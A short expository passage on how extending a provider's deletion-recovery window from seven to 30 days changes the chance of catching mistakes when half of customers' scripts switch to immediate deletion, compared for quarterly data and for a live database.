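How much that matters depends on the data. Suppose a provider extends its window from seven days to 30, and half of its customers' scripts respond by using an option for immediate deletion. For data needed once a quarter, the overall chance of catching a mistake still rises from 7.7% to 16.5%, because the longer window is much more likely to catch one for the half that keep it. For a live database, seven days was already more than enough, so the extension adds nothing for the half that keep the window, and the other half lose their protection.
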